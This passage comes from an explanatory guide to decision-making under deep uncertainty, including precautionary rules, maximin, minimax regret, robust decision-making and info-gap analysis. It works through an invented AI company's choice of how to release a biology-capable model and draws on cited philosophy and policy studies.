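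The RPC comments on the evidence and leaves the decision to the department. An AI company that applies these stages to its own product has no such outside critic unless it appoints one.

### Good reason without any incidents

Many AI hazards have no recorded cases or close analogies, so their plausibility can be judged only by theoretical argument. HSE asks for a sound explanation of how the harm might occur, with peer review where necessary. The philosopher David Resnik lists signs of a plausible hypothesis, including coherence, precision and analogy with known cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also separates plausibility from probability, since people can accept that a threat is plausible while thinking it almost impossible that it will happen.

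Biologists recently used an argument of this kind against creating mirror bacteria, which would consist of mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024 by 38 scientists, argued that these bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and spread widely, because immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to make such organisms. They had no incident to point to and no organism to test, and they thought that making one was at least a decade away. They still recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that this would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

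This was a recommendation by scientists, not a legal ban, but the reasoning behind it shows what a good theoretical argument looks like. The steps rest on established biology, so a specialist who disagrees can say which one is wrong. The claim that "a sufficiently capable model might do something terrible" has no steps to check.

Now suppose the company worries that its own model could help a laboratory build a mirror bacterium. The argument for this hazard has four links:

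1. A mirror bacterium would do grave harm if it got out. This rests on the published theoretical argument.
2. The model would bring the making of one substantially closer. The company has no direct evidence, but it can ask specialists to test the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.
3. Some laboratory would go ahead despite the warning. This is a guess about people, though a plausible one, since respected scientists once had the same goal.
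4. The organism would escape, or someone would release it. There is evidence from a similar activity, because ordinary microbes have escaped from laboratories.

The argument is only as strong as its weakest step. If the company has only a general impression that its model is "good at biology", the weakest step is the second, which connects the model to the harm. The company then has good reason to support limits on mirror-life research, but not yet to restrict the model. If the specialists find that the model solves problems that have been holding the work back, the company has good reason to restrict it. It could do so with little loss by making the model refuse to help with mirror organisms while still helping with other biology.

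### Maximin and the release decision

Decision theorists have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule. The best-known candidate is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. It needs no probabilities, only a ranking of the outcomes. In the company's worst case, the yearly misuse harm, *u*, was 1,000. At that level, publishing the weights (A) loses 900, the monitored interface (B) loses 120, access for vetted users only (C) loses 10, and no release (D) scores 0, so maximin chooses D. At *u* = 10, A gains 90, B gains 78, C gains 39.5, and D still scores 0.

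By maximin the company chooses D and releases nothing. It would do the same for any product that could conceivably do more harm than good, however large the likely benefit. The company avoids an argument about probabilities, but it has to argue about which scenarios are credible instead, because the answer depends heavily on them. Option C breaks even at *u* = 800. If the highest credible value were 700, C's worst result would be a gain of 5 and the company would choose C.

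Few people defend maximin as a general rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice, would use it only in these circumstances:

- Nobody has reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
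- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two offers. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, the extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot.

The biology company's choice is less clear. It has no reliable probabilities, and it can exclude unrealistic scenarios. But choosing D over C would give up as much as 39.5 units of benefit, which might include new medicines, to avoid a possible loss of 10. It is hard to say that people care little about that gain or could not accept that loss, so on these figures Gardiner's conditions don't justify choosing D.

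Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests a rough way to weigh such cases without probabilities, by comparing how much worse one worst case is than the other with what one loses by avoiding it. Moving from A to C improves the worst result by 890 and loses at most 50.5. Moving from B to C improves it by 110 and loses at most 38.5. Moving from C to D improves it by only 10 and loses up to 39.5. These comparisons give the company a very strong reason to reject A, a fairly good reason to prefer C to B, and little reason to go on to D. But the company can make them only if it knows how large the gains and losses are, not just their order.

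In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Sunstein says maximin is generally a terrible idea for regulation. Yet he concludes in a later article that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He also warns that eliminating all of AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Other writers prefer to minimise regret, the gap between an option's result and the best available result in the same future. Steel notes that this can lead to a different choice from maximin.

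### Does precaution forbid everything?

Option D always scores zero, which makes it look safer than it is. If an epidemic began next year, people could die because a vaccine came later than it might have with the withheld model. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid D along with A, B and C.

Sunstein's *Precautions & nature* is a well-known statement of the paralysis objection, which holds that precautions create risks of their own, so a strong precautionary principle rules out the steps it requires and "leads in no direction at all". Critics often add that the weak form is trivial because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and they conclude that the principle is either empty or incoherent.

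Defenders reply that Sunstein criticizes a rule that applies to every risk, however small, while most actual versions of the precautionary principle require a serious threat. They add that in past cases the harms of regulating and of not regulating have usually been unequal. Both points help, but Steel shows that requiring a minimum of evidence isn't enough, because the harms of the precaution may also meet that minimum, and the rule then contradicts itself again.

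Steel answers that a precaution should be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the rule used to justify it does not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest consistent precaution.

Suppose the company begins with the rule "take no action that could conceivably cause mass deaths". Releasing the model and withholding it both break this rule, so it fails the consistency requirement. The company then tightens the knowledge condition to "take no action that could cause mass deaths by a mechanism that independent specialists find credible". The specialists find it credible that someone could misuse the open weights, but not that withholding them would cause many deaths, because other models and laboratories could do most of the same work. The rule now forbids A but not the alternatives. Efficiency then favours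 B if the specialists think that monitoring would prevent mass deaths, and C otherwise. If they had found both dangers credible, the rule would still have contradicted itself, and the company would have had to revise it again.

A register can also paralyse a company by exhausting its budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability alongside ordinary hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends whatever is needed to eliminate any one catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the other dangers. A company with a hundred speculative entries in its register would have the same problem. It can't consider each entry in isolation, and it has good reason to start with precautions that cost little, such as refusing to help with mirror organisms.

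### Peterson's impossibility argument

The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection in 2006, arguing that precaution, as a rule for choosing between options, is inconsistent with other reasonable requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the argument with an example of Steel's, adapted here. The example has four possible results, and −10 stands for a catastrophe.

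| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Gamble 2 | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both gambles average zero, so someone who will trade a greater chance of catastrophe for a greater chance of an excellent result can regard them as equally good. But gamble 1 is more likely to end in catastrophe, so anyone following a precautionary rule must prefer gamble 2 and can't also regard the two as equally good. Peterson's proof doesn't need exact probabilities, only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another. Besides the precautionary rule and the willingness to make such trades, he assumes that people can rank all their options and that they never prefer an option to one that does at least as well whatever happens.

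Boyer-Kassem objects that believers in precaution would reject the trade, because they think some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to make up for. He also points out that the proof assumes a complete list of outcomes, which people in a state of ignorance don't have.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains even if people can't compare every likelihood or every value. It arises if a clearly greater chance of catastrophe is acceptable in even one case. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, likewise finds it difficult to reconcile precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. These findings seem to rule out treating precaution as an absolute rule, at least for a company that releases capable models, because the company accepts such a trade-off if releasing a model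 appreciably raises the chance of a catastrophe.

Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. The company would keep every option that has the highest average on at least one defensible set of probabilities, and then choose cautiously among those. In the example of the two assessors who gave different chances for *u* = 1,000, A had the highest average on one assessor's figures and B on the other's, so the company keeps both. It then prefers B, whose worst result is −120, compared with −900 for A. Option C would survive the first step only if somebody could defend a chance of at least 18.5% that *u* is 1,000.

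So the company would choose D by maximin, C by Sunstein's comparisons and B by Stewart's method. The three methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to the possible benefits.

### Far-fetched catastrophes

One can imagine almost anything leading to a catastrophe. Manson considers a version of the precautionary principle in which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The usual reply to Pascal is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, releasing the biology model might lead to human extinction, but so might withholding it, if a future plague had a cure that only this model could have found. Because there are mere possibilities of catastrophe on both sides, they can't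 settle the decision.

Nearly everyone who defends precaution therefore requires the threat to be realistic. Turner and Hartzell argue that this standard is hard to set, because if it is too low, every activity counts as a threat, and if it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. Sunstein adds that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgement about its probability.

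He is right about that, but the judgement is much coarser than the one the numerical method needs. Two forecasters who put the yearly chance of an outbreak at 0.005% and 1% can still agree that the mechanism is credible. The standard of evidence can also vary with the remedy. The European Environment Agency discusses using different strengths of evidence for different purposes, and it is reasonable to ask for less evidence before blocking one narrow topic than before withholding a whole model.

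The evidence for a hazard can also weaken over time. HSE accepts that when thorough searches for evidence of a risk keep failing, this may indicate that there is no risk, though it does not treat a mere absence of evidence that way. A company should therefore record who has looked for a mechanism for the harm and what they found, so that it can eventually drop a precaution against a danger that nobody has been able to substantiate.

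### What the register entry needs

A register entry for a precautionary test needs the five fields below instead of the usual likelihood field. The entries are invented and concern how the model might help with mirror bacteria.

| Field | What it records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harm mechanism | Each step from the activity to the harm | The model solves problems that hold up the work; a laboratory makes a mirror bacterium; it escapes and evades immune defences |
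| Grade of evidence | Direct, from a similar case, or theoretical, for each step | Theoretical for the harm; similar cases for escape; specialists' tests of the model on harmless tasks |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be, how many it would affect, and whether anyone could undo it | Widespread deaths of people, animals and plants; probably irreversible |
| Why nobody can assess the risk | The missing facts, and why no study could supply them in time | No organism exists to test; nobody can measure how many laboratories would ignore the warning |
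| Review date | When the company will reconsider, and who will do it | In six months, by an outside panel of biologists |

If the company cannot fill in the fourth field, the entry does not qualify for a precautionary test, and the company should estimate the risk instead.

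## Robust decision-making: testing each option against many futures

Because a precautionary test concentrates on the worst credible case, the biology company learned little from it about how each release option would fare in less extreme futures. Robust decision-making (RDM) covers those futures too. An analyst tests each option against many possible futures, finds the conditions under which it fails, and uses them to choose an option or design a better one.

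Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision-making (RDM). In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who ran its combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics asked what use the insight was if nobody could trust the predictions. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) answered that people can use a model that predicts badly to work out what would follow from each of many different assumptions. If an option does reasonably well under nearly all of them, decision-makers can choose it without knowing which assumption is true.

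The method is meant for deep uncertainty, where experts do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Planning for one best guess is then risky, even when the guess is nearly right. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. A pandemic did come, but the preparations had not allowed for a virus spread by people without symptoms.

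### Framing the decision and choosing the futures

The analysis begins with four lists: the options, the uncertain factors outside the decision-maker's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them, usually in a computer model. For the biology company, the options are A to D, and the uncertain factors are *u* (the yearly misuse harm with open weights) and *k* (how badly the safeguards leak). The measure is the yearly net result, and the relationship is the formula used earlier:

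*yearly net result = benefit − k × leak × u*

The analyst then generates futures, each a combination of values for the uncertain factors. Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if no available information refutes it, which is a much weaker condition than being likely. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures at the start, because if an impossible one turns out to affect the decision, people can examine it and remove it later. But if the analyst leaves out a possible future, the company may choose an option that fails in it and never find out why.

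Some limits are still necessary, because no option does well in every imaginable future. Suppose the company's specialists have found good evidence against the extreme values of 10 and 1,000 for *u*. The company then tests *u* at 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, and *k* at every whole number from 1 to 5. That makes 25 futures, few enough to check by hand. Real studies are far larger. *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) describes one in which the US Bureau of Reclamation ran its models of the Colorado River through more than 24,000 futures, which varied in climate, water demand and political responses to a shortage.

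### Regret and requirements

Once the model has produced a result for every option in every future, the analyst needs some way to score them. One way is to calculate each option's regret:

*regret = best result in that future − this option's result in that future*

Regret is easiest to see in the company's original table, which had three values of *u* and kept *k* at 1. At *u* = 10, option A scored highest, at 90. Option C scored 39.5, so its regret is the difference, 50.5.

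| Option | Regret if *u* = 10 | Regret if *u* = 100 | Regret if *u* = 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: publish the weights | 0 | 60 | 900 | 900 |
| B: monitored interface | 12 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| C: vetted users only | 50.5 | 25 | 10 | 50.5 |
| D: no release | 90 | 60 | 0 | 90 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951. It selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is C. C isn't the best choice in any of the three futures, but it never falls very far short of the best. Maximin selected D from the same figures because it doesn't count the benefits D gives up, which minimax regret treats as a loss.

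Climate researchers still use the rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), for example, collects 100 model structures from the published literature, derives a candidate policy from each, and ranks the candidates by their largest regret across all 100.

Lempert and colleagues have reservations about minimax regret, partly because a single extreme future can determine the choice. This happens when the company moves to its 25 futures. If *u* is 800 and the safeguards leak five times more than planned, C loses 160 and D loses nothing, so C's largest regret is now 160. D's largest regret is 70, from the future in which *u* is 50, the safeguards work as planned, and B would have earned 70. Under minimax regret, the company would now choose D, even though C's regret is above 70 in only three of the 25 futures. Lempert and colleagues add that participants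 in a group decision can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to some future.

RDM analysts therefore often use satisficing instead, which is the economist Herbert Simon's term for looking for an option that is good enough, not necessarily the best. The analyst sets a requirement and counts the futures in which each option meets it. Suppose the company requires a net result of at least 20 a year. The table shows how many of the five *k* values allow each option to meet that requirement.

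| Option | *u* = 50 | *u* = 100 | *u* = 200 | *u* = 400 | *u* = 800 | Passes out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: publish the weights | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B: monitored interface | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| C: vetted users only | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| D: no release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C does best, although it fails in more than half of the futures. D always scores zero, so requiring a score of 20 ruled it out before the company ran any futures. If the company had required only that a release do no net harm, D would have passed in all 25 futures, C in 17, B in 12 and A in 10.

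So the company needs to justify its requirement separately, and researchers disagree about when to set it. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) asks people for their minimum requirements after showing them the trade-offs, so that they understand what they are asking for. But a company that wants to release a model could then choose a requirement that its favourite option meets. It could avoid this problem and still get most of the benefit of seeing trade-offs first by practising on invented cases or past releases, then fixing the requirement before it runs the analysis for the new model.

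### Finding where an option fails

The count of passes shows how often an option fails, but not under what conditions, which decision-makers need to know. RDM analysts look for these conditions using scenario discovery. They mark every future in which the option misses its requirement, then use a statistical algorithm to look for a simple condition that most of those futures share.

*Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) gives an example from the Sacramento region of California, whose 2016 transport plan was meant to meet goals for mobility, equity and greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. The analysts tested the plan against many futures and found that whether it met all its goals depended mainly on the fuel efficiency of cars and on how strongly driving responded to economic growth and to the cost of driving.

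Analysts judge a condition partly by its coverage and density. Coverage is the percentage of all failures that meet the condition. Density is the percentage of failures among the futures that meet the condition. Analysts also want the condition to be simple enough for people to understand and use.

Option B fails in 16 of the company's 25 futures. The table compares three ways to describe them.

| Condition | Futures that meet it | B's failures among them | Coverage | Density |
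|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* is at least 200 | 15 | 14 | 88% | 93% |
| *u* is at least 200 and *k* is at least 2 | 12 | 12 | 75% | 100% |
| *k* × *u* is above 300 | 16 | 16 | 100% | 100% |

When the safeguards work as planned, adding "*k* is at least 2" removes the one false alarm, where *u* is 200, but also leaves out two failures, where *u* is 400 or 800. For a dangerous hazard, a company would usually prefer the condition with higher coverage, because missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm.

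The last condition is exact and can be derived by rearranging the formula. That isn't possible with a model that contains dozens of factors, so the usual algorithms search for a range on each factor separately and would tend to miss a rule about the product of two factors. The simple condition "*u* is at least 200" is also useful to the company because it shows that option B fails if misuse is serious enough, even when the safeguards work exactly as designed. Improving the monitoring is therefore only a partial answer.

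Each option needs its own search for the futures in which it fails. Eker and Kwakkel (2017) warn in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* that policies can have very different weaknesses, so an analyst who picks test futures from one policy's failures may overlook a better policy. Option A fails when *u* is above 80, regardless of *k*, while option C fails when *k* × *u* is above 400.

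### Comparing trade-offs and revising the options

The company can now use probabilities, which Lempert and colleagues think are more useful late in an analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter. It can ask how likely it would have to be that *u* is at least 200 before it changed its choice, instead of estimating the chance of every combination of *u* and *k*.

The analysis averages each option's results over the ten futures in which *u* is 50 or 100, and separately over the fifteen in which *u* is 200 or more.

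| Option | Average if *u* is 50 or 100 | Average if *u* is 200 or more |
|---|---|---|
| A: publish the weights | 25 | −367 |
| B: monitored interface | 35 | −200 |
| C: vetted users only | 28.75 | −30 |
| D: no release | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that *u* is at least 200, B's overall average is 35 − 235*p* and C's is 28.75 − 58.75*p*. These are equal when *p* is about 3.5%. B has the highest average when *p* is below that, C has it from there up to about 49%, and D has it above 49%. A does not have the highest average at any value of *p*.

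Two assessors who put the chance at 5% and 40% should both choose C. Anyone who argues for B must defend a chance below 3.5%, and the company can ask for the evidence. This applies the earlier argument about implied probabilities to one condition instead of a long chain of estimates. The calculation weights the futures within each group equally, and different weights would move the boundaries.

The last step is to use the failures to improve the options, and then run the analysis again. Robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning they change as people learn more. Suppose the company starts with vetted users and learns the value of *k* × *u* after a year. For the next four years it uses whichever of B, C and D gives the best result. Averaged over the five years, this staged release meets the requirement in the same 12 futures as C, but its largest regret is 32, compared with 70 for D and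 160 for C. Its largest regret is smaller because, after the first year, the company moves to B if misuse is mild and withdraws the model if misuse is severe.

The staged release depends on two generous assumptions. The company must be able to withdraw the model, which would be impossible if the weights were published, and it must learn enough about *u* in one year. A year might be enough for fraud, which happens constantly, but if most of the expected harm comes from a rare epidemic, a year without one reveals very little about *u*.

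### What counting futures can hide

An option's number of passes depends on which futures the analyst chose to test, so counting passes does not entirely avoid assumptions about probability. Suppose the company had tested *u* at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, with the same five values of *k*. Publishing the weights would then pass all 25 futures instead of 5, even though the model and the people who might misuse it are the same. Leaving out every value of *u* above 80 has the same effect on the count as giving those values a probability of zero.

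The spacing of the values also matters, even if the lowest and highest stay the same. The company's values double each time, from 50 to 800. If it had spaced five values evenly over the same range, four of them would be above 200. B and C would then pass six futures each, and C would lose its lead. Ranking options by their number of passes treats the futures as equally likely, and there are many ways to divide a range into equal parts.

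Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) concerned terrorism. FEMA derived a list of the capabilities the country needed from those scenarios, so the list was skewed towards terrorism too. The scenarios had no probabilities attached, but choosing so many about terrorism had much the same effect as predicting that most emergencies would be attacks.

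One reply from practitioners is that the method's purpose is to find where a plan breaks, so the count is not the main result. This answers much of the objection in the company's case. The analyst will find that Option A fails when *u* is above 80 however the values are spaced, as long as some of them are above 80. But coverage and density change with the choice of futures, so 88% and 93% describe the company's 25 futures and are not probabilities.

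Lempert and colleagues also insist on testing a wide range of values. By their standard, an analyst can stop at 80 only with information that refutes every higher value, and should include higher values that are merely unlikely. They also suggest treating the probabilities as uncertain and asking how different the probabilities would have to be to reverse the conclusion, as the company did with *p*.

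Mengesha and colleagues propose a more procedural remedy. They choose in advance a few dimensions on which scenarios can differ, such as whether the harm is intended, and then collect a scenario for every combination. They accept that some bias may be unavoidable, since somebody still chooses the dimensions, but other people can see the choice and object to it.

These replies make the hidden judgement easier to find, but somebody still has to decide where each range ends. This requires a rough judgement about likelihood, as does the precautionary requirement that a threat be realistic. RDM's main advantage over the numerical method here is that "we can't rule out 800" is easier to defend than "the chance of 800 is 2%".

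The model that connects the factors can also be wrong. The company's formula assumes that vetting reduces misuse to a twentieth of what it would be with open weights. But vetting may mostly deter casual users, while determined attackers steal an account. C's leak might then be no lower than B's 0.2, which would make C 40 units worse than B in every future. Lempert and colleagues advise varying the model's structure as well as its numbers, though they admit this is harder to automate. An analyst still can't test an option against a kind of harm that nobody thought to include in any version of the model.

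### The lake with an unknown tipping point

In the best-known comparison of RDM with other methods, *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) imagine a town beside a clear lake. Development brings in money but also sends phosphorus into the water. Above some unknown concentration, the lake suddenly turns cloudy, perhaps permanently. The problem resembles an AI release in that the benefits grow steadily while the harm may arrive all at once.

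A university course exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), rebuilds the model and gives its workings. Each year the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and receives more:

*next year's phosphorus = 0.2 × this year's + natural inflow + the town's pollution*

The natural inflow averages 0.1. Once the lake passes its tipping point, phosphorus recycled within the lake adds another 0.25 every year. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy. Scientists who studied nearby lakes conclude that the tipping point lies between 0.3 and 0.9, most probably around 0.8.

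If the town fully trusts that estimate, its optimal strategy is to allow 0.31 units of pollution in the first year and increase the amount gradually, while keeping a moderate safety margin. The exercise compares this with a cautious strategy that starts at 0.01 units, increases pollution more slowly and keeps about twice the margin. The results are totals over 100 years, with later years discounted.

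| True tipping point | Optimal strategy | Cautious strategy | Regret of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 7 | 8, for being cautious |
| 0.3 | −311 | −17 | 293, for trusting the estimate |

The large loss follows from the lake's equation. If the tipping point is 0.3, the first year's pollution pushes the lake past it. The town then learns of its mistake and cuts pollution sharply, but natural inflow and recycled phosphorus alone hold the lake at about 0.44, so it stays cloudy even with no pollution.

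One robustness test in Lempert and Collins weighs an option's regret if the best estimate is right against its regret if the estimate is badly wrong. Given the two regrets in the table, the town should choose the optimal strategy only if it thinks the odds that the estimate is right are at least about 37 to 1. Under another test, an option's regret must be no more than 12, whatever the tipping point. In the exercise, the cautious strategy passes at all seven tipping points tested, while the optimal strategy fails when the tipping point is below 0.6. The exercise didn't fully reproduce the original study, and its cautious strategy was read off a graph, so these figures illustrate the comparison and may differ from the original ones.

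Lempert and Collins compared the optimal strategy with a precautionary approach and with three definitions of robustness: giving up some performance in exchange for less sensitivity to assumptions, doing well enough over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while addressing some of its shortcomings, but recommended robust strategies over optimal ones only when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options. The biology company's four options gave it little to choose from, which is one reason it gained so much from adding a staged release.

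Later studies of the lake had similar results. Singh and colleagues assessed each of the town's aims separately instead of combining them into one score, and found that the strategy with the best expected result performed much worse on every aim once they allowed for deep uncertainty. Eker and Kwakkel searched for good strategies under several unfavourable futures instead of one standard future, and found more robust strategies.

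All of this evidence comes from a simplified model of a lake, and it doesn't show that people who use RDM make better decisions in practice. An experiment by Gong and colleagues, which Lempert describes in his 2017 talk, gives slightly more direct evidence. Participants managed a simulated fishery using either scenarios or forecasts, and only 5% of the available options were robust to the worst cases. Those who used scenarios chose robust options more often and paid more attention to bad outcomes. However, the experiment only compared scenarios with forecasts and didn't test the whole RDM procedure.

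### Applications to AI policy

RDM has very rarely been applied to AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes building a shared simulation model with which AI policy organisations could test their plans against tens of thousands of futures. Its author did not know of anyone doing this for AI governance.

The closest application is a pilot in which Mengesha and colleagues studied what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. They covered four kinds of threat: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and dangerous concentrations of power. For each threat, they collected scenarios across eight combinations of their chosen dimensions. They then judged whether each government capability would apply, whether it would be ready in time, whether anything else could replace it, how effective it would be,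 and what side effects it would have.

Finally, they ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules, which suggests that a government could start on both before settling how much risk it will accept. The order changed under a rule that counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright, with containing models already in use coming first.

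This follows the principles of RDM, but the scores come from people's judgements, not a simulation. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and puts little weight on the ranking. The pilot is better evidence that such an exercise is feasible than that any particular capability deserves priority.

Other recent work is closer to ordinary scenario planning. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports on scenarios ranging from slowing progress to a rapid take-off. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also presents five. A few written scenarios can reveal that a policy depends on an unnoticed assumption, but scenario discovery needs many more. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) argues that AI companies should stress-test their safety policies as RDM does, particularly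 against crises that cross categories, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety controls. The paper doesn't carry out such a test.

One likely reason for the shortage is that river managers already had detailed models of their rivers, while AI developers have no accepted model of how a release leads to harm. A company can still start with a formula as simple as the one used here. It should not expect precise results, but it would learn which assumptions its decision depends on.

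### What to put in the register

A register entry for RDM must include enough detail for another analyst to repeat the test and change its assumptions. The biology company's entry could look like this.

| What to record | The biology company's entry |
|---|---|
| Options, including revised ones | A, B, C and D, and a staged release that begins with vetted users |
| Uncertain factors, with ranges and the evidence for each end | *u* from 50 to 800 and *k* from 1 to 5, with the specialists' reasons for excluding other values |
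| The model linking them | The net-result formula with each option's benefit and leak, and a second version in which vetting deters only casual users |
| The requirement, and when the company set it | A net result of at least 20 a year, which the board fixed before the analysis |
| The failure conditions found | A fails if *u* is above 80, B if *k* × *u* is above 300, and C if *k* × *u* is above 400; D always fails |

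A reviewer should check the evidence for the ends of the ranges most closely, because lowering the top value of *u* from 800 to 80 would make publishing the weights pass in every future.

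## Info-gap analysis: how wrong an estimate can be before an option fails

The test against many futures depended heavily on where each range ended, so the company had to defend 800 as the highest value of *u*. Info-gap analysis doesn't need end points. The analyst starts from a single best estimate, however poor, and works out how far it could be from the truth before each option stops being good enough.

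Yakov Ben-Haim, of the Technion in Israel, developed the method. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, it grew out of work on the reliability of mechanical systems, and Ben-Haim set out the general theory in books published in 2001 and 2006. An engineer designing a bracket doesn't know the exact load it will bear, but can calculate how far the load could exceed the estimate before the bracket breaks. The "info-gap" is the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly.

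### Building the calculation

*Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the method three components: a model of the situation, a model of the uncertainty, and a requirement that the outcome must meet. The biology company's formula for the yearly net result is its model of the situation. To model the uncertainty, it needs a best estimate. Suppose its specialists, pressed for a single figure, put *u* at 50, the bottom of the range they had considered, and admit that they could be badly wrong. The company also assumes for now that the safeguards work as designed, so *k* is 1.

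The analyst builds sets of possible values around the estimate, which grow with a number *h*, the horizon of uncertainty. The simplest choice is to let *u* differ from the estimate by any fraction up to *h*. When *h* is 0, the set contains only the estimate, 50. When *h* is 1, it contains every value from 0 to 100, and when *h* is 3, every value from 0 to 200, since misuse can't be negative. Each set contains all the smaller ones, and there is no largest set. The analyst doesn't assign probabilities to any of the values.

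If U(*h*) stands for the set at horizon *h*, then

*robustness = the largest h for which the option meets the requirement at every value in U(h)*

Suppose the company requires a net result of at least 20 a year, as before. Option B, the monitored interface, does worst at the top of the set, where *u* is 50 × (1 + *h*). Its result there is 80 − 0.2 × 50 × (1 + *h*), or 70 − 10*h*, which falls to 20 when *h* reaches 5. The same steps work for any option with a leak:

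*robustness = (benefit − requirement) ÷ (leak × estimate) − 1*

This gives 0.6 for A (publishing the weights), 5 for B and 7 for C (vetted users only). So A fails if misuse is more than 60% above the estimate, while C still meets the requirement at eight times the estimate.

### The requirement settles the choice

The company can repeat the calculation for other requirements. An option's robustness curve plots its robustness against the requirement, and the table shows some points on each curve.

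| Required yearly result | A: publish the weights | B: monitored interface | C: vetted users only | D: no release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 | Unlimited |
| 10 | 0.8 | 6 | 11 | Fails |
| 20 | 0.6 | 5 | 7 | Fails |
| 30 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | Fails |
| 40 | 0.2 | 3 | Fails | Fails |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | Fails | Fails |

Robustness falls as the requirement rises. If the estimate is exactly right, A yields 50, so a company that requires 50 from A has no room for error. The same is true of B at 70 and C at 37.5. A company that promises the predicted result can therefore count on delivering it only if the estimate is exactly right or too pessimistic.

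The curves for B and C cross at a requirement of about 26.7, with C more robust below that and B more robust above it. Ben-Haim calls this an innovation dilemma, in which the option with the better predicted result is also the more uncertain one. B's predicted result is nearly twice C's, but its leak is four times as large, so an error in *u* lowers B's result four times as much.

Because the curves cross, whoever sets the requirement also chooses the option. A product manager who prefers B only has to persuade the board to require 30 instead of 20, which may look like a demand for higher standards. The company should fix the requirement before anyone draws the curves, as it did for robust decision-making.

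Option D always yields zero, so it is the most robust choice if the board requires only that a release do no net harm, and it fails if the board requires any gain. Info-gap analysis therefore does not help the board decide whether to withhold the model, because the board has already decided that by choosing whether to require a gain.

### Good surprises

An estimate can also be wrong in a favourable direction. Ben-Haim's opposite measure, opportuneness, asks how large an error would have to be before an option could produce some hoped-for windfall:

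*opportuneness = the smallest h for which the option reaches the windfall at one or more values in U(h)*

A low opportuneness is better, because it means that a little luck is enough to produce a windfall. Suppose the company counts a yearly result of 78 as a windfall. A reaches it if *u* falls to 22, which is 56% below the estimate, so its opportuneness is 0.56. B reaches it only if *u* falls to 10, which gives 0.8, and C can never reach it. A is the most open to good luck of the three, but the least robust at a requirement of 20.

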